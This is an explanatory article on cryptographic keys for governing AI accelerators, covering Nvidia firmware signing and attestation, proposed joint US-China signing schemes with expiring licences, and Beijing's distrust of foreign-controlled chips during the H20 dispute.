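# Could the United States and China Jointly Hold the Keys to AI Chips?

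## What are AI chip governance keys, and who holds them today?

AI chip governance keys are cryptographic keys that one or more governments could use to apply an agreed policy to AI accelerators, the processors built to train and run AI systems. The best known accelerators are the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Huawei, in China, makes a competing line called Ascend. An accelerator runs firmware, the low-level code that starts and controls the chip, and the maker can issue new firmware long after the sale. Nvidia's current data-centre GPUs run only firmware that carries a valid digital signature, so whoever can produce that signature decides which firmware they may run.

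Chipmakers introduced signatures to keep attackers out of their products. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed also using them to hold AI developers to limits on large training runs, or to let one country check that another keeps to such limits. Agreement between the United States and China would matter most, but each suspects the other of sabotage and espionage, so some of the proposals would divide the keys among governments. No government has adopted such shared custody, and only Nvidia holds the signing keys for its chips.

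### One firmware update, from the maker to the chip

Suppose Nvidia has fixed a bug in the firmware of one of its GPUs. Its engineers first run the new code through a hash function, a public procedure that reduces a file of any size to one short number, the hash. Any change to the file gives a different hash. Nvidia then signs the hash. In RSA, the signature scheme that its recent GPUs use at start-up, the signer keeps one number secret, *d*, which is the signing key, and publishes two others, *n* and *e*, which form the public key. The signature on a hash *h* is *s = h^d mod n*, the remainder when *h* to the power *d* is divided by *n*. Anyone with the public key can compute *s^e mod n*, and the result equals *h* only if the signer knew *d*. (Real systems pad the hash first, but the principle is the same.) Nvidia's *n* is about 3,000 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to work out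 *d* from it.

The customer then has to download the signed package. Owners of Nvidia's DGX B200 server download firmware by hand from the company's support portal and install it on the whole tray of GPUs at once, according to Nvidia's *Known Issues* for the server. A firmware file in Nvidia's release notes for the larger GB200 system has "prod-signed" in its name.

The GPU checks its firmware's signature when it powers on. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes this process for Hopper and Blackwell, Nvidia's GPU generations of 2022 and 2024. A small, dedicated security processor starts first, running code from read-only memory that no update can alter. The driver, which is the host computer's program for operating the GPU, waits until this processor is ready. It then sends the processor the location and hash of the next piece of firmware,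 along with a signature and a public key. The security processor verifies the signature and, if it is valid, starts the firmware, which then authenticates and starts the GPU's main control program.

The public key in that message arrives with the firmware, so an attacker could send doctored code with his own key and signature unless something inside the chip tied the key to Nvidia. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) places this safeguard in the hardware, where a "root of trust" and a key fused into the GPU together establish the chip's identity and the integrity of its firmware. Unsigned code does not start, and once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset.

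Old firmware still carries a valid Nvidia signature even if researchers have since found a flaw in it, so an owner could reinstall it to exploit the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this. Typically the chip records the lowest version it may run, in fuses or in a counter that can only increase, and rejects anything older. Nertney and Mandakolathur list rollback attacks among the threats that Nvidia's secure mode covers. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that customers who use the company's secure AI features on Hopper server boards with firmware 1.8.0 or later have no supported way to return to 1.7.1 or earlier. A governance scheme would need rollback protection, because without it an owner could escape a new rule by reinstalling earlier firmware.

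### What a chip can prove about itself

Signatures determine which code may run on a chip, and attestation lets someone elsewhere find out which code is running. An attestation is a statement, signed by the chip, about its identity, firmware or activity. On an Nvidia GPU, the process works roughly as follows. The verifier, who may be a customer renting the GPU in someone else's data centre, sends a random number. The GPU hashes its firmware and certain settings, adds the random number, and signs the bundle with a private key unique to that chip. The verifier checks the signature, checks Nvidia's certificate that the key belongs to a genuine GPU, and confirms that the random number matches, which rules out the replay of an old report. Finally, the verifier compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version.

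Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items that this process can report for a single GPU. They include the hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver and start-up firmware versions, whether secure start-up is on, whether debugging access is off, and whether the measurements match the reference values. Many of the others concern whether certificates are valid. No item covers where the chip is, who owns it, what it has computed or how much. Although the list includes the driver version, nothing in the process directly checks the driver program on the host computer, and the GPU signs measurements of its own firmware and fuses, according to an answer to *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* on Nvidia's developer forum.

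A current GPU can prove what it is and what firmware it runs, but it cannot prove that nobody has used it to train a forbidden model. Some of the hardware needed for such a proof already exists. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering review of twenty proposed mechanisms, that Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power. But these counters were designed for debugging, and firmware can reach them, so they are weak evidence against an owner who wants to cheat. An inspector would also want to read the performance counters, but Nvidia switches them off in its full secure mode because an eavesdropper could use them to infer a customer's workload.

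A report also describes a chip only at the moment the chip produces it, so an owner could pass the check and then load different firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests remedies including a hardware counter that records every firmware change, queries at random times that the chip must answer quickly, and electricity meters outside the chip that confirm it has run without a break. All of this assumes an intact chip, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia's protections are not meant to withstand "sophisticated physical attacks." A cloud customer can accept that exclusion, but a government worried about a rival state with its own chip laboratories probably cannot.

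### Permission that runs out

With attestation alone, a chip keeps running whatever its report contains, but a chip that needs an operating licence stops or slows down without a signed permission that has an expiry date. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compares these licences to the product keys that unlock commercial software. A security module on the chip would require a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time.

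*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more detailed design, with thousands of small security blocks spread through the chip. Each block generates a random number and outputs it. The owner sends these numbers to the licensing authority, which signs them, and returns the signatures to the chip. Each block checks its signature against a public key in read-only memory and, if it is valid, adds to a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disables circuits that the chip needs to work. Old licences can't be reused because the random numbers are new each time. Ansari estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than one per cent of an H100.

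The chip doesn't need a permanent network connection because it can check a licence locally. Staff at a data centre cut off from the internet could carry the numbers in and out by hand, although the design's roughly ten kilobytes of outgoing data might still worry the operator of a secret facility. The authority can stop a chip by not signing its next licence, without ever sending an order. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, concludes that whoever holds the licence-signing key is the governing authority, regardless of the organisation chart.

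Nvidia says its GPUs contain no backdoors or kill switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, published the denial in August 2025, days after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he also argued that such controls should never exist, because a built-in switch is a single point of failure that hackers would look for. He cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip that gave the government access through keys held in escrow. Researchers found flaws that let outsiders tamper with the system, and the existence of the government's access undermined users' confidence. Reber accepted optional software that works with the user's knowledge and consent.

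### Reading, changing, stopping

A key can give its holder three different powers over a chip, and much of the argument about shared keys depends on which of them would be shared.

Reading a chip's reports requires the least access, because checking a signature takes only public information. In principle any government could do it, but today it would have to rely on Nvidia, which certifies the chips' individual keys and publishes the reference values. A verification-only key would let a second party check or co-sign the reports and do nothing else.

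Changing the code is a much larger power, because new firmware can alter the reports and add restrictions that were not there before. As an early step, CNAS proposed firmware updates that would put a first version of an operating licence on chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling. Nvidia may therefore be right that its GPUs have no kill switch and still hold the key that could sign firmware adding one. Nvidia can block anyone else's firmware but, judging by its update instructions, cannot force its latest version on a machine, so owners can protect themselves by not installing it.

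Stopping the chip requires an enforcement key, which can restrict or disable the chip when its holder uses it or withholds it. The power to change the chip's code can also be a power to stop it. If a chip stops working unless it installs new firmware every few months, anyone whose signature the update needs can stop the chip by withholding that signature.

### How product security became a policy proposal

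A January 2024 CNAS report on American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, proposed controls that followed the individual chip. These would replace broad bans, which took markets away from American firms and which smugglers evaded anyway. According to the report, AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sold chips with many of the necessary functions; an iPhone, for instance, uses them to block unauthorised applications. The chips still needed to resist tampering by an owner with time, money and physical access to the hardware, and the report estimated that leading firms would take between 18 months and four years to develop this protection. It treated international agreements as a later application. The manufacturer or a regulator would have held the licence key, and the plan gave no role to a rival government.

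That changed with the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a concept proposed by David "davidad" Dalrymple, then at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an accelerator sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, openly designed processor that monitors all data going in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. The second processor would accept new firmware only if *k* out of *n* authorised parties signed it, and would require an update about every three months. To prevent the signatories from tightening the rules indefinitely, the chip could always fall back on a permanently approved minimum, such as a cap on how many chips may work together.

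Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) retreated somewhat from this in the fuller version, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which ARIA commissioned. They left open who sets the rules, "from simply the owner of the chip up to a quorum of states", and treated chips that only verify as a serious alternative to chips that enforce. They had come to think that states might see binding rules on a chip as a violation of their sovereignty, and that fully automatic checking was probably not achievable. Ansari's April 2026 review found that the international proposals were still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage, and that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as reliable counting of computation on the chip, were among the least mature.

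Whether Washington and Beijing could share such keys depends on three things, the first of which is trust. Each government would have to believe that the chip, its firmware and the other side's key do only what the two have agreed. Outsiders cannot easily be confident of this with today's products. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together Nvidia's security design from scattered sources and experiments, and fill some gaps with informed speculation. To build trust, Petrie and colleagues propose published designs, a supply chain that all parties monitor, and laboratories that take sample chips apart.

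A shared key controls only the chips built to respond to it, so older, smuggled or domestically made accelerators would remain ungoverned. Petrie and colleagues concede that some concentrations of computing power will always escape control, and that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave any agreement by producing ungoverned ones.

The last is incentive, since even a trusted, far-reaching key will not keep a government in an agreement if it expects to do better by cheating. Petrie and colleagues think an agreement would be stable as long as each major power expects to lose more in security if the agreement collapsed than it would gain by defecting.

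## How would joint signing work, and what happens when one side refuses?

Under joint signing, a chip accepts new firmware only if both governments have signed it. The most developed plan for this is in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last part of the flexHEG study. In that plan, a second processor in the flexHEG enclosure, called the guarantee processor, would apply the rules. The states whose consent is needed, called approvers, must all sign every update. Each update expires after a set time, three months in the paper's example, and a chip locks if it has not received a newer version by then. A smaller number of approvers can extend the current version, so that one dispute does not stop every chip.

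No one has implemented the plan. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and still cites Aarne and Petrie among its sources for automatic enforcement on the chip. It assesses only technical feasibility, not friction over sovereignty, which would probably cause two suspicious governments most of their trouble.

### One update, two signatures

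Suppose Washington and Beijing agree on a new version of the rules. Each signs the firmware file with its own key, and data centre operators load the file with both signatures. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the checking procedure in pseudocode. The guarantee processor ignores signatures from anyone not on its list of approvers and repeat signatures from the same approver, then checks the rest against public keys it has held since assembly. With two approvers, it installs the file only if it finds two valid signatures. An update can also change the list, so the two governments could later add a third approver if both signed the change.

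Requiring two signatures is ordinary engineering. The CHIPS Alliance, an industry body, publishes Caliptra, an open-source security block for chips. Caliptra's specification includes "dual signature verification", in which the manufacturer signs to confirm that firmware is genuine and the device's owner signs to ensure that only authorised updates are installed. If the owner declines an update, the only consequence is that the device keeps its old firmware.

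An expiry date makes refusal more serious, but Petrie and Aarne explain why a scheme might need one. If chips only report on themselves, updates can be voluntary, because each report shows which rules the chip is running. If the chips must enforce the rules, an operator who dislikes a new rule could decline to install it. Petrie and Aarne propose an operating licence that expires and sets a minimum firmware version, so that the guarantee processor stops any accelerator with older firmware. The processor uses a secure clock to determine when the licence has run out. A counter of working cycles could do the same job, but an operator might secretly leave chips idle to save up running time.

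A shorter licence lifetime makes new rules take effect sooner but gives operators more work, particularly at sites with no internet connection. With a three-month lifetime, an operator can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Aarne and Petrie suggest perhaps a month for the first versions, so that the approvers can fix bugs quickly, and longer once the firmware is stable. For sites with no internet connection, Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences over a one-way link that lets nothing out.

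The internet already depends on signatures that expire. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, signs the top level of the domain name system so that computers can check that it is authentic. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) describes a ceremony every three months with trusted representatives from around the world. In February 2020 a malfunction in a safe's security delayed one ceremony, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). The pandemic then threatened the next ceremony, and the trade news site Domain Incite (2020) reported that validation would fail from July if it did not take place. In *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020), ICANN announced that it would produce nine months of signatures at once, with only seven people in the room.

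Nobody involved wanted the signatures to lapse. Two rival governments would face the same accidents, and signing further ahead would protect them too. But a government can't withhold a signature it has already handed over, so it would give up its veto for each extra month it signed in advance.

### Four ways a signing round can go

With a larger group of approvers, an extension could require a majority, but with only two governments, it can require either one signature or both. The table applies Aarne and Petrie's reasoning to Washington and Beijing. In this scenario, all governed chips are running version 1, which is about to expire, and the two governments have been negotiating a stricter version 2.

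| What the governments do | If one signature can extend version 1 | If an extension needs both signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Both sign version 2 | Operators install version 2 before version 1 expires. Neither side gains, except that whoever installs last has a little longer under the old rules. | The same. |
| One refuses to sign version 2 | Either government extends version 1, and all chips keep running under the old rules. The side that prefers the old rules gains. | Version 1 runs until it expires. The refuser keeps the old rules only if the other side also signs an extension. |
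| One refuses to extend version 1, with no version 2 agreed | The other signs alone and all chips keep running. The refuser gains nothing. | All governed chips on both sides lock on the expiry date. The side that depends less on them gains. |
| Both sign version 2, then one secretly signs an extension of version 1 for its own chips | The secret signer's hidden chips keep running under the old rules while the other side's chips follow version 2. The secret signer gains. | The hidden chips reject the extension because it has only one signature. Nobody gains. |

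When one side refuses a new rule, the old rules tend to stay in force. Aarne and Petrie accept this in exchange for protection against abuse, since no government can use the system to push through a rule that serves only itself. But the most risk-tolerant approver can also block stricter rules. If Washington thinks a kind of training has become dangerous and Beijing doesn't, or the other way round, the chips will continue to allow it.

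A worse defect of the one-signature extension is that either government could use it to keep hidden chips running under rules that both have agreed to replace. Suppose new evidence persuades both governments to lower the permitted size of training runs, and both sign version 2 of the rules. One of them then signs a three-month extension of version 1 and sends it by courier to a data centre that the other doesn't know about. The chips there accept the extension because its signature is valid. They receive only what their operator gives them, so they can't detect that version 2 exists. The government could repeat this every three months.

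Engineers who distribute software call a similar trick a freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps a computer on outdated software by sending it the same old messages. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, guards against this by letting the computer detect it. The design also holds up if an attacker steals fewer keys than the required number of signatures. Neither protection helps here, because the computer's owner is the one cheating and, where a single signature is enough, each government already has all the keys it needs.

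Requiring both signatures prevents secret extensions, but it also lets either government disable every governed chip by refusing to sign. As the expiry date approaches, one of them can demand a concession in return for its signature. Its own governed chips would lock too, so the threat is weak if it relies on them as heavily as its rival does. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a government that has found a way around the controls on its own chips. By refusing to sign, it could disable its rival's chips while its own kept working. This danger is separate from any plan to use the lock as a weapon in a crisis. The government could also let the old rules continue and veto any change that would release its rival from them. Aarne and Petrie think the possibility of being trapped this way could make binding rules unacceptable to many important states.

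They also consider accepting the veto. If advanced AI could affect everyone's survival, one can argue that its development should continue only while all the major powers consent. This is easier to defend if the chips used for research are separate from those that run finished models, particularly in critical systems, so that a failed negotiation halts new development without disrupting existing services.

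### Making refusal and cheating less useful

One remedy for the secret extension is to make chips prove which firmware they are running. This would reveal any chip on version 1, and rollback protection would stop an operator from installing version 2 for an inspection and going back afterwards. But a government can leave chips out of the check by claiming that it lost them in transit, when they are in the hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each device its own operating licence, which the authorities would refuse to renew for missing chips. The other side would then want proof that nobody had secretly renewed one. Petrie and colleagues point out that this is much harder than proving a licence exists, which only requires showing it.

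Aarne and Petrie would also restrict the signing itself. Each government would keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed. The device would keep a record and would not sign a message that conflicted with an earlier one. Once a government had signed version 2, it could no longer extend version 1. This fails if the government has another copy of the key, which it could use to sign anything. Aarne and Petrie think proving that a government has not signed something would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key, and they leave the details to further research. Witnesses could watch the two governments create their keys, much as ICANN's representatives attend its ceremonies, but they could not easily rule out a copy made later.

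A baseline ruleset deals with the hostage problem instead. It is a permanently approved minimum to which a chip returns when its current ruleset expires. The baseline could cap cluster size, but this would work only if each small cluster's outside connection were too slow for it to join a larger one. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the baseline could also allow particular workloads that the authorities had permanently approved, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards. If the authorities approved the most popular models, most chips that serve users could work without a licence, and only developers would need to apply for one.

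With a permissive baseline, a government that refused to sign would stop its rival's frontier research but not its banks or hospitals. Aarne and Petrie think the scheme might then need no extensions, which would also remove the risk of secret ones. This looks like the best version of the design for two governments because every update needs both signatures, nobody can extend an old one, and a deadlock returns all chips to the same baseline.

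A baseline that the authorities could not withdraw would be difficult to get right. Petrie and Aarne note that a generous baseline leaves less to govern, while a very strict one is almost the same as having none. The authorities could not repair a flaw in the baseline without the users' cooperation. They might also approve a model permanently and learn years later that it was dangerous. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very challenging to build into early devices. They also doubt that a major state would agree to a system that could shut it out of frontier research indefinitely. With a baseline, a refusal to sign would be less of a threat, but it could still block the work that matters most to both governments.

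Another way to avoid the problem is what Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet, a set of rules that can only loosen. The chips start with strict rules that never expire, and operators install an update only if it gives them more freedom. If one side refuses to sign, every chip keeps running as before. But the governments could never add a restriction or force anyone to install a security fix, and better algorithms might eventually make dangerous training possible within the original limits. Aarne and Petrie imagine using a ratchet mainly after a serious AI incident, when governments agree that the danger is real but disagree about how far it extends.

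Petrie and colleagues also describe an alternative to joint signing. Each government would bind its own chips to a set of rules that it could not undo for a fixed period, and the chips would provide proof of this to the other side. If both promised to renew some time before the period ended, a missed renewal would serve as a warning. They could take turns committing a portion of their chips, so neither would have to commit all of its chips first. Neither government could lock the other's chips, but neither could stop the other from leaving when its commitment ended.

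### Who builds the processor that checks the signatures

Joint signing depends on the guarantee processor, which would count the signatures, read the clock and apply the baseline. A government with secret access to it could ignore the other's refusal. The two governments would have to agree on the design of the processor and its enclosure before they could share signing power.

Reviewing an existing design would be the quickest option. Aarne and Petrie are wary of commercial designs, because chipmakers rush products to market and build them for lower stakes than a treaty between rivals. The security functions are also often tied to the rest of the maker's proprietary chip, which makes them hard to copy. Open-source designs such as Caliptra would avoid much of this, but a deliberate weakness can be very hard to spot. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-running suspicion that the US National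 Security Agency (NSA) subtly weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. In a detailed review, the designers would have to justify each choice to the other side, and even that might not satisfy a very suspicious government.

If the two governments designed the components together, both could object during the process, and anyone who wanted an odd feature would have to explain why it was better than the alternatives. Aarne and Petrie think joint design is most worthwhile for the enclosure, because protection against physical tampering is a less established science than cryptography and its security is harder to prove mathematically. The processor's logic and firmware are easier to check afterward, so the governments could adapt an existing design for those and build only the enclosure from scratch.

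If the United States and China could not work together at all, each could make its own processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden instruction in the American processor to accept an update without Beijing's signature would fail, because the Chinese processor would reject the update. Other countries could trust the device too, unless they thought the United States and China were colluding. Aarne and Petrie suppose, as an illustration, that security costs would rise from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's price, which they don't think would rule out the approach.

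The comparison would still have to happen somewhere both sides trusted. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, each made by a different side. Alternatively, each side could make the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have a strong incentive to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie reject this kind of exchange for the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in its licensing mechanism might let the maker restrict the other side's chips.

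Researchers have already used duplication to protect against hidden changes to hardware. *Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (2021) describes an earlier technique, SAFER PATH, that runs the same program on processors from different vendors. In *A Touch of Evil* (2017), Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues built a cryptographic device from 120 tamper-resistant chips. Each chip holds only a share of a secret, so the secret stays safe as long as at least one of the chips sharing it is uncompromised. But they assume that an attacker could make a compromised chip stop working, and a system that needs two processors to agree has no spare if one stops.

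Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and letting any two outvote the third, but the two governments would first have to find a third maker they both trusted. They also warn that using several makers may increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the chip. With only two processors, either government could build its own to fail on command, stopping the other side's accelerators without refusing to sign. The failure might pass for an ordinary fault.

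## Why does Beijing distrust chips whose firmware is controlled abroad?

Chinese officials worried about foreign control of their computers a decade before anyone proposed governance keys. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed that American intelligence agencies had planted code in exported technology to spy on targets overseas. Within about eighteen months, according to iTnews' *China suspends invasive cyber security rules*, Beijing was advancing a series of policies favouring "secure and controllable" technology. Regulators applied the idea first to banks, then to critical infrastructure, and in 2025 to Nvidia's AI accelerators. Whether holding half of the signing authority would satisfy them depends on what they fear and how much of the policy is driven by fear.

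### What "secure and controllable" requires

The first detailed rules applied to banks. In September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission and three other government departments issued Circular No. 39, which required banks to make 75 per cent of their information technology secure and controllable by 2019. From 2015 each bank had to raise the share by at least 15 per cent a year and spend at least 5 per cent of its technology budget on research towards the goal.

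Chinese regulators required banks to do more than keep spyware out of their systems, according to KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015). A bank also had to master the know-how behind its systems and avoid losing it to contractors. And it had to guard against supply-chain risk, the danger of being unable to get maintenance, support or upgrades because supplies had stopped or intellectual property rights prevented it. The regulators wrote this for bank servers, but it closely fits AI accelerators too. An Nvidia GPU with no hidden code would still carry this supply-chain risk, because only Nvidia can sign its next firmware.

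In December 2014 the banking regulator and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology followed with Circular No. 317, which sorted bank equipment into 10 categories and 68 subcategories, each with its own requirements. Banks were to start with mature products such as network devices, storage and smaller servers, and to pay for research on replacing mainframes and databases. The circular also called for source code to be filed, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015). A foreign product could qualify in principle if its maker disclosed how it worked, and foreign suppliers could share their core know-how through joint ventures or joint research with Chinese firms. According to iTnews, Beijing wanted products that were either developed in China or supplied with source code that Chinese inspectors could read.

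Trade groups from the United States, Europe and Japan objected, and in April 2015 the two agencies suspended the December circular. According to USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*, Zhao Zeliang, who ran network security at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, explained the suspension to foreign trade associations. He said parts of the guidelines did not fit China's national principles and needed revision, but the government would still require the banking regulator to improve security.

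The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, carried the idea beyond banking to operators of "critical information infrastructure", mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises. Article 35 requires these operators to go through a security review when a purchase of network products or services touches on national security, according to Inside Privacy's *China issues new measures on cybersecurity review of network products and services* (2020). The trial rules for the reviews, translated in DigiChina's *Interim Security Review Measures for Network Products and Services* (2017), aimed to raise the "secure and controllable levels" of such products. The CAC and eleven other agencies issued the final rules in 2020. These cover computers, servers, storage devices, databases, software and cloud services, according to China Justice Observer's *Cybersecurity Review Measures of China*.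 A later revision, translated in AppInChina's *Cybersecurity Review Measures*, extended them to online platforms whose data processing may affect national security.

The Chinese buyer must report a purchase, though the authorities can also open a review themselves, and the foreign supplier bears the consequences. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) describes the case of Micron, an American memory chip maker. The CAC began reviewing the company on 31 March 2023 and failed it on 21 May. Some infrastructure operators had to remove Micron's products, and many companies not covered by the rules became wary of buying them.

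Beijing also had a programme to replace foreign technology. East & Partners' *CBRC may delay foreign technology rules* (2015) described a national strategy to remove most of it from banks, state-owned enterprises and the military by 2020. The work continued long after 2020. In August 2025, the huge Xiluodu dam stopped using Western industrial chips over security concerns, according to a headline in a Hoover Institution press digest (2025).

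### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator for China after Washington restricted sales of more powerful chips. The Trump administration blocked the H20 too in April 2025, then let sales resume in July. In the same months, American politicians proposed ways to track chips after sale. The Chips Security Act, a bill before Congress, would add location verification to controlled GPUs. Representative Bill Foster proposed a bill that would make Nvidia build tracking into its chips to prevent smuggling to China, according to Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025). The White House's AI Action Plan, published in late July, recommended exploring location checks "to ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern."

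China's Ministry of State Security had already warned publicly on 21 July that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips, devices or software and use them to turn on microphones or collect data. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips and operating systems.

On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia. In its notice, which Geopolitechs gives in full, the CAC cited the American calls for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. It told the company to explain the risks in the H20 and submit supporting material. The CAC alleged serious security problems but described no test of an H20 and named no specific flaw. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and this one was not a formal review like the one Micron had failed.

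Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. A few days later it published its longer rejection of kill switches, which compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* reported that on 1 August a commentary on a *People's Daily* social media account asked how anyone could trust Nvidia and demanded "convincing security proofs". News outlets around the world took this for a formal editorial in the Communist Party's main newspaper, but David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, pointed out that the newspaper never printed it. A young editor had posted it on WeChat with a chatty video, and Bandurski read it as an attack meant to go viral, not an authoritative statement from the leadership.

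The most detailed Chinese case against Nvidia's H20 chip came on 10 August from Yuyuantiantan, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Yuyuantiantan's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) describes several ways to disable an H20. A hidden circuit in the power management module could cut the power after, say, 500 hours of use. Altered start-up firmware could check the chip's location or authorisation and stop it from starting if the check failed. An update to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers depend on, could activate a dormant backdoor. Because Nvidia sells the H20 almost entirely in China, the account argued, Washington could use any of these methods without harming anyone else.

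The account then turned to the CNAS report on on-chip governance, which helped to start the American debate on operating licences. It presented the think tank's proposal as a mechanism that the United States had designed, and listed licence expiry, location checks, workload monitoring and limits on cluster size as forms of control over foreign users. A treaty between the two countries would need the same functions, so an adviser who proposed one in Beijing would have to explain why they should no longer count as backdoors.

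Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by 12 August the Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government or national security work. Later that year, Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* relayed a Reuters report of a stricter rule that allowed only domestic AI chips in new state-funded data centres. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would judge more advanced projects case by case. Reuters' two sources did not know whether the rule applied nationally or only in some provinces.

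In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, but the Chinese government was slow to approve purchases and sales stayed small, according to The New York Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). By mid-2026 Beijing was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on a national network of data centres, with at least 80 per cent of the technology coming from domestic suppliers. Nine Chinese AI chips had recently passed a government security review that cleared them for use in sensitive sectors, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*.

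In November 2026 Washington began to require licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. China's Commerce Ministry called the rule an abuse of export controls. Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. For now, a shared key built into new Nvidia chips would apply to almost no legal sales to China.

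### How much of this is about security?

Sabotage is Beijing's best-founded fear. The bank rules treated the loss of upgrades as a security risk in 2014, years before the dispute over AI chips, so nobody invented the concern to attack Nvidia. American policy has also given Beijing grounds for it. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and cut off much of China's rented computing power in November 2026, after which Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the new rule "sets everyone back in China." Both steps showed that Washington is willing to take computing power away from Chinese companies, though neither involved a chip's firmware. American researchers have published designs for cutting off computing power through the chip itself.

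However, neither the CAC nor Yuyuantiantan produced a working kill switch. Chinese experts who supported the summons also spoke conditionally. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, discussed what would follow "if" the chips really carried such risks. Chinese buyers have not acted as though a shutdown were close. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that the country's top AI laboratories still build their flagship models on Nvidia hardware. Reuters' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has deep ties to the Chinese military, bought two H200s in October 2026 and rented more Nvidia capacity through five contracts. The two chips were for a management school, but the purchases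 suggest that even military-linked institutions find the risk tolerable for some work. Officials seem to want Nvidia out of the systems whose failure would matter most to the state, and the August 2025 notices were strictest for those systems.

Fear of espionage explains the origins of the policy better than it explains the case against accelerators. Snowden's disclosures concerned real tampering with exported equipment. The State Security Ministry's examples of cameras and microphones do not apply to a GPU in a server rack, though a compromised GPU could in principle leak the models and data that pass through it. The concern about location has a more direct basis, because members of Congress and the White House openly proposed to collect that information. According to a headline in the Hoover digest, the United States had also placed trackers in shipments of AI chips. American officials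 would call this policing smugglers, but to Beijing it looks like a foreign government learning where machines are inside Chinese data centres. Beijing also has a practical reason to object, since the information would help Washington enforce its export controls.

Industrial policy best explains the breadth of the measures. Circular No. 39 openly aimed to increase the use of domestic technology in banking. The Yuyuantiantan article ended with complaints unrelated to backdoors, that the H20 has only about 20 per cent of the H100's computing power and misses a Chinese energy-efficiency standard. The industry ministry asked Alibaba and ByteDance, both commercial companies, why they had bought H20s instead of Chinese products. Since most Chinese data centres have received some state funding, a ban in state-funded projects reaches far beyond secret or critical systems. Haishi Li, an economist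 at Hong Kong University, told Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, that Chinese chipmakers now "have the whole Chinese market" because of American controls. Steven Hai of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University told Pak that Beijing wants to shift to domestic products in the long term.

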